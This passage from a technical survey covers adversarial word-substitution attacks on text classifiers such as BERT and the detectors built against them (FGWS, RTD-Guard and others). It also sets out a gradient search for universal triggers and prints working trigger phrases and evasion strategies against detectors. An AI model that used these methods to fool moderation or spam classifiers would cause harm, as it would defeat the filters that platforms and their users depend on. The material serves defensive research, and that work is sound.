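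| Short film reviews | Prioritized | 74.7% | 69.1% | 68.9% | 84.8% |
| Short film reviews | Genetic | 57.0% | 57.2% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| Short film reviews | PWWS | 65.6% | 59.6% | 57.4% | 78.2% |

FGWS got its best results against the prioritized baseline, the attack used to tune it. The tuning may have helped, but DISP also got its best results against that attack. Against the two real attacks, FGWS caught about four fifths of the adversarial long reviews and about three fifths of the short ones.

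FGWS performs well above chance, but it still makes many errors. If 100 of 10,000 long reviews came from PWWS, FGWS would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 920 others. A stricter γ reduces the false alarms. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the adversarial long reviews and 31.7% to 67.2% of the short ones, depending on the attack and the rate.

For the older networks, the baseline was a cruder method that replaces only words missing from the training data, choosing a related word at random. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

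| Texts | Network | Genetic, FGWS | Genetic, cruder method | PWWS, FGWS | PWWS, cruder method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Convolutional | 83.5% | 37.9% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Long film reviews | Recurrent | 78.0% | 34.3% | 77.4% | 41.7% |
| Short film reviews | Convolutional | 60.3% | 49.9% | 63.9% | 55.1% |
| Short film reviews | Recurrent | 62.8% | 51.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% |

A spelling check looks only for unknown words, so it misses much of what FGWS finds. But if the false positive rate was close to the intended 10%, the F1 scores on short reviews imply that FGWS caught only about half of the adversarial texts.

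Attacks are probably harder to detect in short reviews because each word matters more. Rewriting an unaltered short review can also change the classifier's output, which forces the defender to set γ higher. Rewriting unaltered reviews lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points on short reviews and by at most 0.2 points on long ones.

### Substitutes that are not rare

FGWS cannot replace a substitute that is common in the training data. In one example from Mozes and colleagues, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" in a review to "the same ancient killings". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training data, so FGWS changed nothing and missed the attack. In another review, PWWS changed "hard to resist" to "laborious to hold". FGWS kept both substitutes and replaced "unmistakable", a word from the original review, with "subtle".

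Attacks that take their words from a language model produce more substitutes of this kind, because the model tends to suggest words that people often use in that context. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) ran FGWS on texts written to mislead DistilBERT, including texts from BAE and TextFooler, two attacks that the original experiments had not covered. The table gives the share of adversarial texts that FGWS caught.

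| Texts | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 82.7% | 77.6% | 50.2% |
| News, by topic | 84.6% | 79.4% | 44.0% |
| Short film reviews | 67.8% | not tested | 18.5% |

FGWS detects TextFooler's texts nearly as well as those from PWWS, but it misses at least half of BAE's. Many of these misses may matter little, since BAE often reverses a review's actual sentiment. That reason does not apply to TF-adj, a stricter version of TextFooler. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) also found that FGWS was weaker on TF-adj, and they too attributed this to the method's reliance on rare words.

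Some attacks reverse the pattern and replace words with more common ones. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, studied a neural network that paraphrases whole sentences, and collected 1,489 paraphrases that changed a sentiment classifier's answer. The paraphrases used slightly more common words than the human originals, such as "various responses" for "knee-jerk reactions". A classifier given only word frequencies could still tell paraphrases from originals with 69% to 72% accuracy, but a detector that looks only for rare words would miss the difference.

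Misspellings are the rarest strings, but FGWS needs a synonym to replace them with. It can repair a misspelling common enough to have its own embedding, such as one reviewer's "cheesey", which it changed to "cheesy". It finds no replacement for many machine-made misspellings, so *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* gives no FGWS results for TextBugger or DeepWordBug.

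### Ordinary writing that looks rare

The same rule also causes false alarms. In an ordinary review that mentioned a skating video, FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive.

Another reviewer wrote "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd", which FGWS changed to "i disagree recommend this dvd". It also replaced "munich" with "germany" and "consolation" with "win". These changes moved the classifier's prediction from positive with 99.4% confidence to negative with 50.1%. Such errors occur partly because words with opposite meanings can be close together in the embedding space.

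Names, technical terms and dialect give FGWS more words to replace, and each replacement could change the classifier's answer. Mozes and colleagues tested it only on film reviews and counted word frequencies in reviews of the same kind. A filter for medical or legal texts, or for posts by people whose English differs from that in its training data, would probably raise more false alarms unless its developers counted frequencies in similar writing.

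### Attackers who avoid rare words

An attacker who knows about FGWS could search only synonyms as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this made their attacks much less successful because it left fewer candidates. They gave no figures and did not test whether FGWS could catch the attacks that still worked. An attacker could also run FGWS during the search and keep only substitutes that pass it. This would allow rare words as long as the model still gave the wrong answer after FGWS replaced them.

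Counting pairs of adjacent words would make evasion harder. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an attack changes "impressed by this tired retread" to "stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" occurs 22 times in the training data and "impressed" 6 times, but "stunning by" never occurs. Over all six attacks, 93.5% of adversarial texts had a lower average pair frequency than their originals. Only 3.9% had a higher one, about half the share found when counting single words. Lu and colleagues used pair frequencies to train more robust classifiers, not to detect attacks.

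### Adding explanation scores

Other detectors measure how much each word contributes to the classifier's choice of label. Mosca and colleagues remove each word in turn and record the difference between the score of the originally chosen label and the highest score among the other labels. In one adversarial review, an attack had changed "the worst trash" to "the tough trash", and removing "tough" restored the correct negative label. Removing "worst" from the original review did not change the label, because other words also showed that the review was negative.

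A second classifier learns to recognise adversarial texts from the sorted list of these scores. Trained only on long reviews altered by PWWS, it caught 96.3% of those altered by BAE, while FGWS caught about half. But it wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary reviews in a test on PWWS. It also needs one query per word, so a 215-word review takes over 200 queries instead of two.

Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023), in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, combined word frequency with two kinds of explanation score. Attention maps record how strongly the model links each word to the others, and integrated gradients estimate each word's contribution to the model's answer. The system uses frequency again to identify the words the attacker changed, then looks for replacements and refers difficult cases to a human analyst. Its median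 F1 score was 92% across four text datasets and seven attacks, including character-level ones.

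## Detection by context: the replaced-token detector RTD-Guard

FGWS catches fewer of BAE's adversarial texts than of TextFooler's, probably because many of BAE's substitutes are common words. But a common word can still look odd in context, like "ancient" in "the same ancient killings". Contextual detectors look for such words. They assume that a substitute usually fits its sentence less well than the word the writer chose, because the attacker picked the substitute for its effect on the classifier.

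In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector for adversarial text from a language model already trained to spot replaced words. It outperformed six older detectors in nearly every test on a shared benchmark.

### Earlier contextual detectors

The simplest contextual check is perplexity. A language model such as GPT-2 goes through the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words,

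perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability of the word wᵢ. The detector flags texts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

The perplexity formula averages over the whole text, so a few improbable words have less effect in a longer text. Suppose every word of a 40-word article has a probability of 1/50, giving a perplexity of 50. If an attack makes four of the words ten times less probable, the perplexity rises to about 63. In a 200-word review, the same four changes would raise it only to about 52, and ordinary texts often differ from one another by more than that. This may be why perplexity works better on short texts. Against TextFooler, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC of 88.6% on news articles with a median length of 44 words, but 75.1% on film reviews with a median length of 161.

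Without the average, the check did no better than guessing. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, scored each text by the product of its word probabilities. The product shrinks with every additional word, so it mostly measures length. On long film reviews, half of them altered by the genetic attack, the detector was right 49.7% of the time.

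A detector can also keep word probabilities separate instead of combining them into one number. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, summarised these probabilities separately for the beginning, middle and end of a text. They added the text's perplexity, its surface features and measurements from inside the victim classifier, and trained a detector on examples of well-known attacks. It was right 84% to 97% of the time on evenly mixed test sets. The language-model features made most word-level attacks easier to identify than most character-level ones.

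DISP, which finds altered words and then reconstructs the originals, needs altered texts for its training. Liu and colleagues found that it located changed words very well, with an F1 score of 95.1% on long film reviews for the kinds of alteration used to train it. Guessing the originals was much harder. DISP succeeded on 77.1% of reviews in the test with the genetic attack, where success meant that the repaired text got the right label or that repair left an ordinary text's label unchanged.

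RDE (robust density estimation), by Yoo and colleagues, works on whole texts instead of single words. BERT turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers before it chooses a label. RDE compresses the vectors of the training texts, sets aside outliers, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the vectors for each label. It flags any new text whose vector falls where training vectors are sparse. RDE needs no examples of attacks, but it needs access to the classifier's internal vectors.

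WDR, the detector by Mosca and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change. MLMD, introduced in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, instead hides words and has a language model fill the gaps with words that suit the context. An ordinary text should change little, while an adversarial one should lose some of the attacker's substitutes and get a different response from the classifier. MLMD's best detection accuracy was 98.4% on news, 96.7% on long film reviews and 90.1% on short ones. It makes a separate version of the text for each word it hides, so longer texts take more computation.

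### A language model trained to spot replacements

RTD-Guard gets its name from replaced token detection, the task used to train a language model called ELECTRA, released in 2020. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The training involves two networks, a generator and a discriminator:

1. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens in an ordinary text.
2. The generator fills each gap with a plausible token.
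3. The discriminator receives the completed text and estimates, for every token, the probability that it is a replacement.

For example, the program might hide "weak" and "ending" in "The script is weak and the ending is awful". If the generator fills the gaps with "good" and "ending", the discriminator should mark only "good" as a replacement, because "ending" matches the original.

Both networks learn at the same time by reducing a combined loss,

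L = L_generator + λ · L_discriminator

where each part rises as that network gives the correct answers a lower probability. The constant λ is large, so the training concentrates on the discriminator.

An attack such as TextFooler also replaces some of the words in an ordinary text with plausible alternatives. The attack chooses which words to replace by their importance to the classifier, whereas ELECTRA's training program chooses them at random, but both put a word into a sentence that was written with a different one. Zhu and colleagues therefore expected the discriminator to recognise adversarial substitutes without any examples of them. They used the published ELECTRA model without further training.

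### How RTD-Guard checks a text

RTD-Guard takes four steps:

1. Run the discriminator on the text to get a replacement probability for each token.
2. Replace the five most suspicious tokens with a mask, a marker that stands for a hidden word.
3. Query the victim classifier with the text as received and again with the masked version.
4. Compare the classifier's confidence in its first answer before and after masking, and flag the text if the squared difference is above 0.09.

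If x is the text received, x* the masked version and c the classifier's answer for x, the rule is to flag x when

(F_c(x) − F_c(x*))² > 0.09

where F_c is the classifier's confidence in label c. A squared difference of 0.09 means a change of 0.30 in confidence. Squaring has no effect on which texts score highest, but it does remove the direction of the change. FGWS flags a text only if confidence falls. RTD-Guard would also flag an ordinary text if masking raised the classifier's confidence from 0.55 to 0.90.

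In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the attack replaced eleven words in a news report about a Dutch cyclist who won an Olympic gold medal. The table shows one phrase from the report and the classifier's output for the whole text.

| Version | Phrase | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | women's road cycling individual time trial | Sports, 0.99 |
| Altered by the attack | females' routing bicycles capita time experiments | Sci/Tech, 0.63 |
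| After masking | (hidden) routing bicycles (hidden) time (hidden) | Sports, 0.98 |

The other two masks covered "clinics", which the attack had substituted for "centre", and part of "Domingos", which it had substituted for "Wednesday". All five masks therefore covered substitutes, though six other substitutes stayed in the text. Since the confidence in "Sports" was 0.98, the confidence in "Sci/Tech" was at most 0.02. It fell by at least 0.61, which gives a score of at least 0.37, well above the threshold.

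RTD-Guard did not need to find every substitute. Attacks like TextFooler usually stop as soon as the label changes, so the classifier's confidence in the wrong label tends to be low. Removing some of the substitutes is then enough to restore the original label. In Zhu and colleagues' three examples, the confidence in the wrong label was 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72.

### Why masking seldom changes ordinary text

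RTD-Guard masks five tokens in every text, including unaltered ones, so it would raise many false alarms if it often masked words that mattered to the classifier. It seems to avoid this because the least expected tokens in ordinary writing are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words. In a report about the German chancellor's family, it used two of the five masks on punctuation left over from web page code. In another, about email fraud, it masked "chief" in "police chief", which the attack had not changed. The classifier still returned to its original answer in both cases.

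GradMask, one of the detectors in the comparison, instead uses the classifier's gradients to find and mask the words that contributed most to the answer. In an adversarial text, these are often the attacker's substitutes, but in an ordinary review they are words such as "awful" that express the reviewer's opinion. Masking more words caused more false alarms and lowered GradMask's F1 score, while RTD-Guard's score stayed stable or improved.

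How the detector removes or replaces the suspicious tokens hardly affects its performance. Zhu and colleagues tried deleting them, replacing them with the "unknown" token, and filling the gaps with ELECTRA's generator. On news articles, the AUC stayed between 96.3% and 98.4% for every method and attack. RTD-Guard therefore doesn't need to recover the original word, the step that limited DISP.

It is less clear how much of the result depends on finding the right tokens. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked twenty words of each text one at a time and measured how far its embedding moved. The embeddings of adversarial texts moved 1.93 times as far as those of ordinary texts when they chose the words by gradient, and 1.88 times as far when they chose them at random. Adversarial texts therefore seem unstable in general, not only at the altered words.

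Choosing the words by gradient rather than at random improved detection. For TextFooler's attacks on a RoBERTa news classifier, it raised the accuracy of a detector trained on these measurements from 77.5% to 88.7%. Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard with five random tokens, so their results do not separate the two effects.

### Results on the shared benchmark

Different teams had tested their detectors on different adversarial texts, which made the results hard to compare, so Yoo and colleagues published a fixed collection. They generated the texts in advance because some attacks are slow. TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler, took up to 44 hours to process 5,000 long film reviews.

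Zhu and colleagues used the part of this collection that targets BERT, with news articles from AG-News, long film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. The four attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, all of which replace whole words. The researchers left out misspellings because, they said, spelling checkers can often filter them easily, but they did not test that claim.

The table gives the AUC on AG-News.

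| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| RDE | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| WDR | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| RTD-Guard | **98.4%** | **98.3%** | **97.8%** | **97.5%** |

Perplexity and FGWS are much weaker against BAE and TF-adj, whose substitutes suit their sentences better or stay closer to the original words. RTD-Guard does almost as well against these attacks as against the other two. For BAE, this is probably because ELECTRA's discriminator was trained on very similar replacements. ELECTRA's generator fills hidden gaps with words that suit the context, and BAE finds its substitutes the same way.

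With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard detected 97.5% of the news articles altered by TextFooler and 98.1% of those altered by BAE. Across all twelve combinations of attack and collection, it detected between 96.3% and 100% of the altered texts. It fell behind another detector in only one combination, TF-adj on long film reviews, where its AUC was 96.5% and RDE's was 98.0%.

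RTD-Guard performs only slightly better than RDE and WDR, and its main advantage is that it has fewer requirements. RDE requires access to the inside of the classifier, and WDR requires examples of attacks and one query per word. RTD-Guard requires no such access or examples, and it uses two queries for a text of any length. The main experiments used a version of ELECTRA with 335 million parameters, but with a version of 14 million, RTD-Guard still had an AUC of at least 95.1% in every combination.

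Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 news texts, using one graphics card:

| Method | Total time |
|---|---|
| BERT classifier alone | 8.9 seconds |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 seconds |
| RDE | 63.9 seconds |
| FGWS | 78.3 seconds |
| Perplexity | 123.1 seconds |
| GradMask | 168.3 seconds |
| WDR | 384.1 seconds |

RTD-Guard took about 14 milliseconds per text, half of it spent on the two queries to the classifier. It was the fastest detector tested, but a service using it would still need about four times as much computing time as one running the classifier alone.

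How the slower methods rank by speed may depend on how each team programmed them. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, found that FGWS added about a fifth to the classifier's running time on short film reviews. In Zhu and colleagues' test, FGWS took nearly nine times as long as the classifier.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

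A true positive rate of 97.5% sounds close to a solution, but a false positive rate of 10% is high for most filters. Suppose one in every hundred inputs is adversarial. Out of 10,000 inputs, RTD-Guard would flag about 98 of the 100 adversarial ones (97.5%) and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones (10%). The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

97.5 ÷ (97.5 + 990) ≈ 9%.

About ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Catching more attacks would hardly help, since even if the detector caught every attack, only 9.2% of its alarms would be correct at this false positive rate. If one input in a thousand were an attack, about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

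This problem does not appear in the benchmark because attacks are common there. The F1 scores that Zhu and colleagues report for the older detectors are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary texts. With the same two rates, 91% of alarms in such a set would be correct.

If one input in a hundred is adversarial, RTD-Guard would have to cut its false positive rate to about 1%, without lowering its true positive rate, for half its alarms to be correct. Zhu and colleagues don't report detection rates at that level, and the rates can't be derived from the AUC because it averages over all thresholds. They can be much lower when few false positives are allowed. FGWS, for example, caught as few as a third of the adversarial long reviews at a false positive rate of 1%.

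How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged texts. A company measuring customer opinion from thousands of reviews could discard a tenth of them without much harm, provided the discarded reviews were otherwise typical. Yoo and colleagues had this kind of use in mind. The operator of a spam filter or moderation system would have to block 990 ordinary messages or pay people to read them.

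### Texts outside the benchmark

Yoo and colleagues' benchmark also includes short film reviews (median length 16 words), but Zhu and colleagues did not use them. Masking five tokens would hide nearly a third of such a review and would probably change the classifier's prediction for many unaltered texts, so short messages might need fewer masks. FGWS and MLMD both did worse on short reviews than on long ones.

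The adversarial texts in these tests had all changed BERT's answer. In practice, many attempts fail, and a defender may want to catch those too. Gao, Dou and colleagues tested older detectors first on successful attacks alone, then with unsuccessful ones included. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler.

| Texts | Detector | Successful attacks only | Unsuccessful attacks included |
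|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | FGWS | 74.7% | 62.1% |
| Long film reviews | RDE | 83.2% | 77.4% |
| Long film reviews | DISP | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| News, by topic | FGWS | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| News, by topic | RDE | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| News, by topic | DISP | 86.7% | 86.1% |

FGWS lost the most on long reviews, probably because it measures a change in the classifier's answer. When an attack fails, the answer is already correct, so removing the substitutes may not change it much. RTD-Guard also measures this change and would probably miss most failed attempts too. A failed attempt does no damage by itself, but it can reveal an attack in progress. TextFooler sends hundreds of queries for each news article, and nearly all of them contain candidates that have not yet changed the label.

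Some detectors transfer poorly from one attack to another. Tuck and Verma's detector, trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, had an F1 score of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack, whose substitutes come from a language model. RTD-Guard avoids this risk because it isn't trained on any attack, but it depends on how well ELECTRA models the language. Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail on text in other languages unless the defender has a similar model for each one.

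### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks that produced the benchmark texts searched against BERT alone and did not try to evade a detector, so the high detection rates do not show how RTD-Guard would perform against an adaptive attacker. Because ELECTRA is public, such an attacker could run RTD-Guard during the search, as with FGWS, but nobody has measured how many attacks would still succeed.

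Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors for adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which defense was in use.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than making a classifier robust, but Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier.

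The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels a text or rejects it. The system is robust for an ordinary text x up to a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the text received, x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
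2. If it rejects x′, search all texts within a distance of ε/2 from x′ for one that it does not reject, and use the label of that text.

Suppose an attacker has altered x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search in the second step must find a text, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. Any text the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x. The system never mislabels a text it accepts within that distance of x, so the new classifier answers correctly and is robust up to ε/2.

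For text, the distance could be the number of replaced words. A detector that withstood every replacement of up to six words would yield a classifier that withstood every replacement of up to three words.

The result holds only if the distance between texts is a metric, which means, among other things, that going from one text to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The number of replaced words meets this condition, but whether a reader would give two texts the same label is not a distance. The classifier is also robust only to changes half as large as those the detector handles, so detection remains easier by a factor of two.

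The classifier may be far too slow to use. A 40-word text with 50 candidates for each word has about 1.2 billion versions with exactly three words replaced. At RTD-Guard's speed of 14 milliseconds per text, checking them all would take about 200 days. So a detector could be robust without yielding a practical robust classifier. Tramèr argues, without claiming proof, that this objection is weaker than it seems, because a lack of training data, rather than of computing time, appears to limit robust image classifiers.

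Finally, the theorem applies to detectors that withstand the worst attack within the distance, but most researchers test only a few known attacks. When Tramèr treated the published results of 14 image detectors as if they held for every attack, the results for 12 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attack, while the best existing classifier reached 30%. He attributes such figures mainly to tests that did not include adaptive attackers. Other researchers later defeated several of the detectors.

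The same calculation is possible for RTD-Guard, though only roughly. Tramèr estimates the accuracy that a detector's results imply by subtracting three error rates from 1. On AG-News, RTD-Guard wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts and missed 2.5% of TextFooler's, and the BERT classifier mislabelled 7.5% of unaltered texts:

1 − (0.10 + 0.025 + 0.075) = 0.80

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed about nine words in a typical news article. If RTD-Guard were equally reliable against every possible change of that size, there would also have to be a classifier with at least 80% accuracy against any replacement of up to about four words. The theorem does not rule this out, but Zhu and colleagues claim much less, and tests with four fixed attacks cannot show that RTD-Guard is that reliable.

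### Text rewritten by language models

An attacker can also avoid single-word replacements. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that perplexity checks and a detector based on a large language model missed 77% to 100% of fluent adversarial rewrites produced by language models, depending on the test. Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on such rewrites. RTD-Guard looks for a few tokens that do not belong in their sentence, and a fully rewritten sentence may not contain any.

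## Universal triggers: one phrase learned for every input

An attack with a universal trigger adds the same short phrase to every text, whereas TextFooler and TextBugger run a new search for each one. For example, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a favourable film review often makes one classifier label it negative. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found this phrase in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, and most later work on triggers builds on their search method. Behjati and colleagues published a similar attack the same year.

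### One objective for a whole collection of texts

Suppose an attacker may only put extra words a in front of a text x, and wants the classifier f to answer with a particular wrong label y*. For a single text, the attacker needs

f(a; x) = y*

where (a; x) is the text with the extra words in front. A universal trigger has to work across a whole collection D, so the attacker looks for the phrase a that minimises

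average over all x in D of L(y*, f(a; x)).

The loss L is low when the classifier gives y* a high probability. Because the attacker minimises the average loss, the best trigger for the collection may not be the best for any single text. In the invented example below, the attacker wants three positive reviews labelled negative and compares two words. The middle columns give the classifier's confidence p in "negative", and the loss is −log p.

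| Added word | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Word B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | **0.59** |

An attacker targeting only the first review would choose word A, but word B is better for the whole collection because it changes all three labels, though only barely.

The universal objective also differs from the one that TextBugger and TextFooler use:

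| | TextBugger and TextFooler | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | One text x | Every text in a collection |
| What the attacker chooses | An edited version x′ | One phrase, added to every text |
| Goal | A wrong label for x | A low average loss for the label y* |
| Limit on the change | Similarity S(x, x′) of at least ε | Only the length of the phrase |
| Use on new texts | Requires a new search | Requires no further search |

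Because the objective drops the similarity condition, the search can find triggers that add an opinion to the text, even though they leave the original words in place. The easiest way to make a favourable review look negative is to put "awful" in front of it, and a reader might then also judge it negative. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a list of sentiment words to exclude such triggers.

### How the search works

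The search needs white-box access to a classifier and a collection of labelled texts. To make positive reviews look negative, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the length of the trigger and start with a neutral phrase, such as "the the the".
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of positive reviews. For each trigger word, compute the gradient of the loss for "negative", and average it over the batch.
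3. Use HotFlip's straight-line approximation to estimate how every word in the vocabulary would change the average loss at that position, and keep the most promising ones.
4. Run the classifier with each of these candidates and keep the one that gives the lowest loss. Repeat with new batches until the phrase stops changing.

Averaging the gradient makes the trigger general, because a word that helps on only a few reviews contributes little to the average. The search can also keep several partial phrases at each step, but Wallace and colleagues found that this hardly improved attacks on classifiers. For the sentiment classifier, they tried 20 candidates per position and kept only one phrase.

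Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. A one-word trigger lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

### Results on sentiment and inference

Wallace and colleagues found each trigger using one set of texts and tested it on another. The sentiment classifier was a recurrent network trained on short film reviews. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

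They also attacked a classifier that uses ELMo, a model that computes word embeddings from characters and context. A single four-character string, "u^{b", lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. A dictionary lookup would flag that string, so a spelling check can still catch a universal trigger.

The triggers were far more effective on natural language inference, the task of deciding how a statement relates to a premise. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", then "A man is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" is neutral. Each trigger was a single word placed in front of the statement. Wallace and colleagues chose the words using two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, then tested them on a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo, which they had not used in the search.

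| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Version with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | None | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
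| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

The paper's headline result is a fall in entailment accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. These figures match the three models' average accuracy without a trigger and with the trigger "championship". The trigger "nobody" lowered the average further, to 0.23%.

Some of the effect of "nobody" may not be a mistake, since a reader could take the word as a negation. "Championship" can't be read that way, yet with that word in front, Decomposable Attention classified 98.4% of the entailment examples as neutral.

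The triggers also transferred almost perfectly to the version with ELMo, probably because all three models had learned from the same data. Triggers transferred less well in question answering, where Wallace and colleagues added phrases to a paragraph to make a model give an answer they chose. One trigger made the model it was built on answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions, but it worked on only 5.9% to 9.4% of them with three other models. Building the trigger on two models at once raised the best of those three results to 30.7%.

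### Words that give away the label

To find out why single words had such a large effect, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data. They used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) · p(label))]

where p is a share of the training data. The value is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose a third of all statements are contradictions, but 90% of the statements containing "nobody" are. The ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.33, or 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. (These numbers are invented.)

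In the real data, "nobody" had the highest PMI with "contradiction" of any word. Most other trigger words also ranked near the top for the label they produced, though a few, such as "adoptive" for "neutral", did not. The models had apparently learned to use single words in the statement as evidence for a label, without comparing the statement with the premise.

Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by adding high-PMI words without running the search. Adding "no" reduced Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. An attacker could therefore make this model misclassify nearly all entailment examples using only word counts from its training data.

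The shortcut also suggests why contradictions were harder to attack. Models tend to answer "entailment" when the statement shares many words with the premise. A fixed word cannot increase that overlap for every premise, so triggers rarely produced that answer.

Word counts alone are less effective on other tasks. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, attacked a version of BERT that detects unfair clauses in online terms of service. An eight-token trigger from the gradient search lowered its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Eight words chosen by their association with fair clauses lowered it only to about 60%. But choosing words this way requires no access to the model, so leaked training data would be enough for an attack.

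### Comparison with attacks on single texts

In the DARCY paper, Le and colleagues compared a universal trigger with three attacks that search separately for each text. All four attacks targeted a convolutional network trained on short film reviews from two collections, MR and SST. Each attack could change or add at most two tokens per text. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack for the negative and positive classes.

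| Attack | MR, negative | MR, positive | SST, negative | SST, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 91.9% | 48.8% | 90.1% | 60.3% |
| TextBugger | 91.9% | 46.7% | 87.9% | 63.8% |
| TextFooler | 70.4% | **25.9%** | 65.5% | 34.3% |
| Universal trigger | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Universal trigger, after similarity filter | **29.2%** | 28.3% | **30.0%** | **28.1%** |

The unfiltered trigger far outperforms the other attacks, but its texts did not have to meet the sentence-similarity threshold applied to TextFooler and TextBugger. Le and colleagues therefore applied the same threshold to the trigger's texts and removed those that fell below it. They write that the filtered trigger still significantly outperforms the other attacks. That is true in three of the four columns, but TextFooler did slightly better on the positive class of MR.

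A platform could not use this filter as a detector, since it never sees the original text.

The limit of two tokens favours the trigger. TextFooler typically changes three or four words in a short film review, so the limit would stop many of its searches early. Under the limit, TextFooler reduced the convolutional network's average accuracy on MR to about 48%, compared with 11.5% for BERT without the limit. The classifiers differ, so the limit cannot explain the whole gap, but TextFooler would have done better with more changes.

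A trigger can add any word in the vocabulary, including one that expresses an opinion, whereas TextFooler has to replace a word already in the text with a synonym. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, "charming this movie is such a waste!", the added word "charming" makes a negative review look positive.

Sentiment words probably account for much of the trigger's lead. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran Wallace and colleagues' search on SST without excluding sentiment words. The search found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, whereas "zoning tapping fiennes" had left accuracy at 29.1%. Adding "bad bad bad", without any search, reduced it to 37.8%. A fairer comparison would exclude sentiment words from the trigger and let each per-input attack make as many changes as its constraints allow.

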